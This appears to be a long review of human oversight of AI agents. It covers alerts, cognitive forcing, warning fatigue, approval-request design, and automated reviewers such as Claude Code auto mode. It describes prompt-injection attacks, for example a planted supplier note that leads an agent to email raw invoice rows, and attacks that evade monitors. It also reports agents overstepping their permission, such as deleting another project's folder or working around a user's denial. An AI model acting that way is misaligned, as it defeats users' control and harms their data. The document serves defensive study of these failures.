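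The two experiments may disagree because they required different checks. Programming skill helps someone see that a function mishandles refunds, but it helps less with a malicious package that has a plausible name, since the code that uses the package can look good. An expert needs a reason to look up who published the package. A company that relies on senior staff to review an agent's work should therefore show them where the agent got its material as well as the finished result.

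Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people often didn't realize they had missed something. In 34 of 43 tasks with an unresolved silent defect, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A system that treated typing as a sign of careful review would probably interrupt the wrong people.

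### When a warning reassures people

The transparency preference is the most awkward of the six patterns for a designer because the safeguard itself causes it. Li and colleagues found that participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often reported larger increases in trust than those who saw the disclaimer. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes a similar effect with disclaimers, arguing that people may take a statement such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and self-awareness.

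User satisfaction can hide this problem. In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while people who noticed it rated it 3.96 (p = 0.007). Li and colleagues interpret the high ratings as evidence that users value the interruption, but ratings were higher among the people the alert had failed to protect. A company that chose its warnings by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with one that reassures users without helping them notice attacks.

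Alerts may also change how people treat outputs without one. A manager who has seen the system flag two CVs may conclude that it has checked and approved the other 298. Designers could test for this by including attacks that the detector misses and comparing how often people catch them with and without alerts.

### Changing decisions without raising awareness

People can resist an attack without noticing it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured whether warnings changed what people chose. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at ten set points. For example, it flattered the user, slipped in topics nobody had asked about, or warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate AI model monitored the conversation, and an animated dog barked when the model detected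 manipulation.

The researchers compared five groups of 30:

| Group | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of such a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

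Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. Half the people without warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning. Yet people who saw this warning were hardly more likely to flag manipulative messages themselves, at 4.3% compared with 3.7% without a warning, so a test that measured only awareness would not have shown the benefit. They may have seen no need to flag a message that the warning had already marked.

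These results are more relevant to attacks than results from tests with honest errors because the conversations were manipulated, but the chatbot followed a fixed plan and did not adapt to the warnings. Manipulation was also very common, and about two thirds of the alerts in the dismissable-warning group appeared on planned manipulations. People would probably pay less attention to alerts if only 1 in 56 were real, as in the earlier example of rare attacks. The measure covers only manipulative suggestions, so the results don't show whether people also became warier of the chatbot's good advice.

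### Making people think before they accept

The compulsory reply is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick, habitual judgement as people make a decision. Other examples make people wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or decide for themselves before they see it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested those three designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, and sometimes also the AI's confidence. Others had to click for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

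| Measure | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: also chose the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did far worse on those questions than people with no AI. For the full decision, including the replacement, the fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

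The last row of the table shows that overall accuracy barely changed. Since people caught more of the AI's errors, they must have rejected more of its correct suggestions. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and about 67% with forcing. This 5-point loss on correct suggestions roughly cancelled out the 19-point gain on wrong ones.

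These are rough estimates, but they show why forcing people to think about every case can backfire. If the gains and losses stayed the same, forcing would make people about 4 points less accurate overall with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time. It would help only if more than about a fifth of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Designers should therefore reserve it for cases where an error is unusually likely or harmful, such as when a detector has found hidden text in a CV.

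A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases a day would also add up to 50 minutes. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5), but did not rate them as significantly less trustworthy or less pleasant to use. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more on the full decision. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the accuracy of people who enjoy it less rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups clearly improved at choosing the ingredient to remove.

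Newer results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They also cite research in which presenting the AI's assessment as a question improved people's judgement more than a causal explanation did. In their own experiment, the compulsory reply did not significantly reduce compliance, but its effect also did not differ significantly from that of the dismissable warning. The experiment accepted any reply, so people could type a word or two and move on.

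Unlike a compulsory reply, deciding first lets the person form an answer before the attacker's wording can influence it. If the AI's answer differs, the person has a reason to check. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this against manipulated advice, so people might still abandon a correct first answer when they read a persuasive explanation. Deciding first also works only when the person can do the task alone in reasonable time, such as when a doctor writes down a provisional diagnosis. A manager can't rank 300 CVs before looking at the agent's ranking.

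### Keeping warnings from wearing out

Habituation, a declining response to something a person meets repeatedly, begins almost immediately with security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to measure people's responses to repeated warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second exposure and kept falling after that.

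*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes evidence that people who learn to ignore warnings in one place do the same in similar places. Doctors who learn to ignore warnings in their hospital's email system could therefore also ignore alerts from their AI adviser, even if those alerts are rare and accurate.

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week to test warnings that gained a symbol or a red background, jiggled, or grew larger as they appeared. Attention to ordinary warnings fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. Attention to warnings that changed fell substantially less.

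Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed phone apps. People heeded both unchanging and changing warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower with changing ones. BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications*, a university summary of the research, reports a 20% improvement but doesn't make clear whether this means percent or percentage points.

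Warnings that change appearance also lose their effect eventually, according to *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing. They have been slow to spread. *APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool that explains phishing emails, reported no known browser or email program that varied the look of its phishing warnings. The technique could also help an attacker, since people who expect warnings to look different each time may find a fake one harder to recognise. To limit this risk, a designer could change the colour and layout but always display warnings in a part of the screen that the agent can't write to.

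Warnings that interrupt people work better than notices placed nearby, at least at first. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a browser study in which 79% of people heeded warnings that blocked the page, compared with 13% for warnings that did not. Timing also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings much less when the warnings arrived at a pause in the main task. For the hiring agent, a good moment would be after the manager finishes reading a CV and before the agent sends any invitations.

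Attention can also fade when there are no warnings. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 9% (one of 11) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that people become alert after a failure and relax after a success. However, people who had not yet seen an obvious failure resolved 39% of silent defects. Fading alertness could explain a return to about that level, but not a drop to 9%. With so few tasks, the result is only tentative.

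*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes countering the decline by moving people between tasks, giving them regular practice without AI, and testing whether they catch planted errors. These ideas are sensible to try, but habituation research supports them only indirectly.

### Evidence the attacker cannot write

An explanation can help people only if they examine it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. An attacker who controls the explanation can also make wrong answers convincing. When Fan and colleagues tested adversarial explanations, people trusted well-argued wrong answers almost as much as correct ones.

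Counter-arguments share this weakness. They reduced over-reliance in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, where no attacker could tamper with them. An attacker who controlled them could supply weak objections that leave the reader more confident in the wrong answer. Even a model the attacker does not control can produce useless objections if it reads the same tampered file. For example, if the file falsely says that a job candidate has ten years' experience, the model might object only that she is overqualified.

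A separate monitor reduces the problem. The barking dog ran on a different model from the chatbot, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a third party could run such a monitor without sharing the chatbot company's incentives. But a monitor that reads the same conversation can be vulnerable to text an attacker has written for it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information.

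The safest evidence comes from a source that the attacker could not have changed along with the AI's answer. For a suspicious fare, this is the price on the ride company's own website. For a software package, it is the publisher's entry in an official registry. For a CV, it is the page as a person sees it, shown beside the text that the software extracted. The agent's summary of these sources does not count, because a compromised agent could misreport them.

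If someone may have forged the original record, the doctor will need to contact the laboratory or repeat the test. Because records take longer to read than a summary, a good alert would open the record at the relevant line and give the doctor something specific to check there, such as whether the patient's nine scores add up to the total in the agent's report.

Researchers have not compared independent records with counter-arguments on the same task during an attack. The case for records is that HAT-Lab found large gains on easily checked tasks, and that an attacker has to compromise a second source to defeat the records.

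### Training people or changing the design

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which people experience attacks safely. More than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. This figure covers people who noticed an attack, although one summary in the paper attributes it to "deceived users". These participants had also just read descriptions of the attacks, and it is easy to promise to be careful after that.

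A much larger trial measured what people did after training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Anyone in a training group who clicked a phishing link immediately saw a lesson, while people in the control group saw an error page.

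Trained employees had a click rate on phishing links 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones. Click rates varied much more by email, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The compulsory annual security course had no detectable effect, since people who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

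More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than other people in the interactive groups. This may mean that the lesson worked, or that more careful people were more likely to finish it. Among people who received static lessons, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, possibly because only people who kept clicking received several lessons.

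Phishing differs from agent-mediated deception, and a realistic simulation may teach more than a web page. Still, the trial gives strong reason not to treat a stated intention as evidence of safer behaviour. It also shows why a control group is useful, since a company without one could have mistaken the drop in clicks for the effect of its training if the later emails had been less tempting.

Some evidence suggests that feedback on a person's own mistakes can help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked, the share of silent defects participants resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though their confidence hardly changed. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice.

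HAT-Lab participants who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed 19.6% of attacks, compared with about 11% for the others. Li and colleagues see this self-reliance as part of a "security mindset". But participants reported it after the task, so the measure has the same weakness as the study's trust ratings. The researchers also did not test whether training can produce this mindset.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues made the closest comparison between training and design. Their briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, which was not statistically significant, and the dismissable warning reduced it by 18. Both benefited from the short test, because people had little time to forget the briefings, which came only minutes before the task, or to grow tired of the warning. Until someone compares the two over several months, a company has better reason to spend its money on easy checks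 at the moment of decision, which employees don't have to remember, and to use simulated attacks mainly to test those checks.

### Matching the intervention to the failure

The table pairs each of HAT-Lab's failure patterns with the intervention that seems most likely to help. No one has tested these pairings directly.

| Failure pattern | Intervention | Best evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
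| Task-focused tunnelling | An alert at a pause in the work, before the action takes effect | Simulated attacks: people noticed 25.0% with an alert and 8.6% with a disclaimer | People who still miss the attack may trust the agent more |
| Partial verification | The system chooses which items to check, including late ones, and opens the original records | Simulated attacks, indirect: alerts helped most where checks were easy | Checking takes time, and an attacker may have forged the record |
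| Utility override | The system holds a risky action until the person completes a check | Browser warnings, no AI: 79% heeded warnings that blocked the page and 13% heeded those that did not | Delays, which tempt people to find a way round the check |
| Transparency preference | A warning that names a specific problem to check and makes no promise of protection | Manipulative chatbot, indirect: a specific warning cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, but its effect on trust is unknown | People may take the absence of a warning as approval |
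| Algorithmic adherence | The person decides before seeing the AI's answer | Honest errors: forcing designs cut over-reliance from 64% to 48% on one of two measures | More time, and more rejection of correct advice |
| Vigilance degradation | Fewer warnings, with a changing appearance | Phone permission warnings, no AI: people heeded changing warnings more over three weeks | Fake warnings may be harder to recognise |

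## Designing approval requests for AI agents

Before taking an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, many AI agents ask a person to allow or deny it. This approval request may be the last chance to stop an agent that an attacker has compromised.

### How an approval request works

The language model inside an agent does not open files or send email itself. It writes a tool call, a structured instruction to use a particular tool, and a program called a harness carries it out. The harness also decides whether to ask the user first. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six coding agents and found three kinds of control:

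- Policies on built-in tools determine which files the agent can read or edit, and when it must ask.
- Filters compare shell commands, text commands that can run any program on the computer, with lists of safe and dangerous patterns.
- Sandboxes limit which files a command can reach.

Coding agents have different default safeguards. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox without network access and follows a separate policy on when to stop and ask, according to *Agent approvals & security* (OpenAI).

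A typical request lets the user allow the action once, deny it, or allow similar actions from then on. "Similar" can be very broad. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked to run a script that replaced a word in one file. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can edit almost any text file the user owns.

Requests also tend to show the command without explaining its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

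### Why people end up allowing everything

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not give the user enough information to decide; a few involved both.

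These figures show how review fails but not how often, because nobody files a report when a user approves everything and nothing goes wrong, or when a user denies a dangerous command.

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention after many requests to approve an agent's actions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before an experiment. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. When the same people used an ordinary approval interface in the experiment, they chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of their decisions. The first result therefore measures how many people reported the habit, not how often they act on it.

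A high approval rate also doesn't show by itself that users are approving requests carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and concludes that many are clicking by reflex. But OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it examines.

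To test whether people catch dangerous approval requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users.

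### The case for human approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 let users write rules. None used intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request. The researchers also found none that used risk-adaptive screening, the approach they favour, which approves low-risk actions automatically and asks a person about high-risk ones.

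They give five reasons why agents cannot do without human participation:

- Requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague for a model to judge every action against.
- Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, so a better model would not help.
- An attacker who can fool the agent's model may be able to fool the model that checks it.
- A user who writes "only read files in this folder" states her intent directly, while a model has to infer it.
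- Companies that build agents independently chose to keep people involved.

Wang and colleagues accept that human approval currently works badly, but they argue that it can scale. They cite browser warnings, which became more effective after researchers simplified the wording and showed them less often. They also argue that missing information and reviewers' vulnerability to attack will remain problems even if models improve.

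The argument from industry practice now counts against human approval, because the companies have since moved towards automated review. On March 24, 2026, before the survey's cut-off, Anthropic released a research preview of auto mode, in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Auto mode closely resembles intent anchoring because it checks whether the user authorised each action, but Wang and colleagues may have excluded previews or classified it differently. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Codex now has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a separate agent assesses requests to act outside the sandbox.

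### The case for automated review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles each action:

1. It allows file reads, searches and other tools that cannot change anything.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a model that first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
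4. If the quick check flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

This resembles risk-adaptive screening, except that auto mode usually blocks a risky action where Wang and colleagues would ask a person.

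On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both checks together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second check also let more of the dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both. Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is strong evidence against asking ordinary users to screen long streams of commands, but much weaker evidence about an engineer guarding her own database. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so the test also did not cover cases where only the user knows what she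 wants.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work or habits could explain some of the gap.

Wang and colleagues' concern that attackers could fool the reviewing model is harder to settle. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages. An attacker therefore cannot reach the classifier directly through text on a web page. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with permission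 checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

The results for OpenAI's agent are better evidence that automated review helps under attack. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results don't show how well either reviewer would resist an attacker who had studied it.

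Anthropic's account of its classifier's failures partly supports having people review an agent's actions. In most of the missed actions that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to tell the reviewing model exactly which files, services or jobs the agent may change.

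The evidence favours having software screen routine actions and people supply information the software lacks. Three other designs try to collect that information in different ways.

| Design | What the user decides in advance | What happens at each action |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped permissions | Nothing, or a few firm limits | Runs if it falls within an earlier permission, otherwise asks how much to allow |
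| User-written rules | Allow, ask or never, for each type of consequence | Follows the rule |
| Consequence-based requests | The task and its limits | Asks, and shows what the action would do in light of earlier steps |
| Automated screening | Optional settings | Runs, blocks or refers the action to a person |

### Permissions with a narrower scope

A user who chooses an ordinary "Always Allow" when an agent asks to search a sales folder may also be letting it search her whole home directory, because the permission covers the search tool in any folder. Wang and colleagues found that such permissions accumulate, and that only two of the 21 systems they studied gave users any way to reduce them.

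*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool call, a language model describes what data the call reads, where the results go, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. If an earlier permission covers all four, the call runs. If the call breaks a firm limit, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients", ConLeash blocks it. Otherwise it asks the user and offers several scopes for the permission, such as this file, this folder or the parent folder. The user's choice becomes a permission for later calls.

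In the experiment, each of the 16 participants did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They gave lasting permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons. ConLeash's lasting permissions were narrower and let 41.9% of calls run without a new request. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In three further tasks, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote in their own words. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

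The main results cover what people permitted and how they felt about it, but not how often they stopped a harmful action. The study therefore shows that people will use narrower permissions, without showing that they make better decisions with them. The researchers also assumed that the tools were not malicious.

The researchers tested detection separately, on 50 recorded sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of 291 cases in which the agent went beyond an earlier permission, while auto mode caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because they labelled the cases using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. But some of the differences still matter. In one session, for example, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

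ConLeash is also slower than its headline figure of 8.2 milliseconds, which covers only checking the rules. The language model first needs 4.69 seconds to describe each call. Without stored results, these descriptions would add about three minutes to a task with 40 calls.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people decide badly when an agent interrupts them, they might decide better beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

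One group approved or denied every action. A second group used an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and requested approval for the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
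|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Rules did not reliably save time either.

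Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions later, when the agent requested approval. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach, but participants could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

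It is unclear why people with rules approved so much. Cautious people may have chosen "never", so fewer of their refusals would have appeared among the requests. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed the system had already removed the worst actions, but Yan did not ask them.

In the automated-review group, the reviewer referred every overreach action to a person, but people approved 46.1% of them. These people saw eight fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, yet did no better. Cutting the number of requests may not restore attention, at least in sessions this short. A screen that refers everything suspicious to a person can stop only the actions that person rejects.

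The study involved no attacker, and overreach is not always harmful. For example, 88% of the group that approved every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. After the first round of random assignment, the study added participants only to the rules group, although the first-round results were similar.

### Requests that show the whole workflow

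A single action can look harmless when earlier steps have made it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices and may send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

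One approval interface shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and its consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Each claim links to the recorded step behind it. A separate monitor, not the agent, supplies the facts by tracking which files the agent made from which data. The approval covers only the details the user saw, and the system checks again if those details change.

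The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
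| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence view. Both views took people more than twice as long as the short description, so showing them for every action would tire people.

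The scenarios included attacks, but the attacker did not adapt to the reviewers, and every consequence statement in the user study was correct. In a separate test without people, the monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. An attack strategy designed to evade the monitor reduced the share of multi-step violations it caught from 86% to 75%. A reviewer who trusts the consequence statement could be worse off when the monitor misses a violation, and the researchers recommend testing this.

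*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that receives a command's text and a report of what the command actually did before the system keeps the result. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, holds all of an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user reviews them together at the end. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because a password leak can't be undone. Sending an email can't be undone either, so it also needs a check beforehand.

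### When a system learns from past clicks

A designer could reduce requests by having the agent learn what each user usually approves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

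These are self-reports from volunteers, and the study did not compare people's approvals with what they would have chosen after careful thought. Still, the finding is a problem for any system that treats a click as a preference. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. In its evaluation, when a simulated developer approved 95% of example decisions, the agent inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and skipped its review of low-risk plans. It kept the checks for security-sensitive files, which limits the damage from a wrong inference.

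It is often impossible to tell a careful user from a careless one by their approvals alone. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that a set of 50 requests contains no dangerous ones. In that case, a user who reads every request and a user who reads none could leave identical records of 50 approvals, and the system might then relax its checks for both.

Measuring accuracy would not expose the problem, because always predicting "approve" would match 97% of Claude Code users' decisions. An attacker who could make the agent produce many harmless requests could also build up a record of approvals before the agent requested the action the attacker wanted.

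A safer system would use past approvals only to suggest a permission. After the user approves several emails to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow future messages to that person while still asking about new recipients, as Yan proposes. The user would then make one deliberate decision, knowing what it allows.

Denials can mislead users too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several requests and then found that the agent had carried on in another way. He could not tell whether it had respected his limits. An approval request should let the user choose between blocking a single command and forbidding the action by any means.

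### One task under two designs

This example extends Hossain and colleagues' invoice task, and its numbers are illustrative. An accountant asks an agent to reconcile a month of invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent takes 40 actions, and the last one would send the raw rows. Under the first approval design, the agent asks the accountant about every change, command and email. The second design limits the agent's permissions, screens its actions automatically and bases approval requests on the actions' consequences.

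| Agent's actions | Number | Requests in the first design | Requests in the second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting: agree on a folder and limits | – | 0 | 1 |
| Read files in the invoice folder | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Write working files there | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run calculations there | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Email known suppliers a question | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Email report.csv to the auditor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
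| Total | 40 | 18 | 2 |

At the harmful action, the accountant would see something like this:

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send report.csv to the auditor | Send report.csv to the auditor |
| Her instruction | Not shown | "Summary totals only" |
| Consequence | Not shown | The file was built from 412 raw invoice rows |
| Evidence | None | Links to the rows and to the step that copied them |
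| Choices | Allow once, always allow, deny | Send only the totals, deny, allow once |

The number of requests is a poor measure of either design. If the accountant clicked "Always Allow" on the agent's first requests to write a file, run a command and send an email, the first design would produce only those three requests, and the agent would then send the raw rows without asking.

Hossain and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the remaining risk. With a short description, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. In the second design, the email would go out about 32% of the time, either because the monitor missed the problem (10.8%) or because the monitor caught it and the accountant approved it anyway (24.2% of the remaining 89.2%). If the system blocked whatever the monitor caught, the risk would fall to about 11%.

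Blocking can sometimes stop harmless actions, since the monitor also raised false alerts on five of 120 of them. But here the action contradicts the accountant's own instruction, so the system has good reason to block it and have the agent prepare a file with only the totals. If she has changed her mind, she can change the instruction. The system can ask her only when the monitor lacks evidence, such as when it could not trace a file's origin.

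The request at the start also deserves more of her time than any of the 18 in the first design. If she gives the agent access to her whole drive when it needs only one folder, 37 of the 40 actions could reach files unrelated to the invoices without triggering a request.

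## Making checks hard to predict and protecting data about users

An attacker can stay below a risk threshold by splitting a large payment into small ones. Attackers can similarly exploit any fixed checking habit, such as reading only the first few results or checking less after a week without errors.

In *Position*, Fan and colleagues suggest making people's checks harder to predict. A self-driving car, for example, could compare its camera's reading of the road with map data at random moments, so that someone who had altered a road sign would have more trouble knowing when the driver would trust the car without a check. They also suggest hiding or scrambling the signals that reveal a person's habits, and watching for odd interactions that might be an attacker's probes. They offer these ideas as future work and did not test them. Their simulation included no random checks, so it can't show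 how much such checks would help.

### How often to check

An inspection game is a simple model of an attacker who decides whether to risk a check. Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 4 and getting caught costs 16. If q is the chance of getting caught, the attacker's average gain is

4 × (1 − q) − 16 × q

This reaches zero when q = 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%. Above 20%, attacking loses more than it gains.

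The chance of catching an attack is the share of actions that someone checks multiplied by the share of attacks that a check catches. After an alert, people in HAT-Lab noticed a quarter of attacks. If checks catch attacks at that rate, someone has to check 80% of actions to have a 20% chance of catching an attack.

| Share of attacks a check catches | Share of actions to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | Checking everything is not enough |
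| 25% | 80% |
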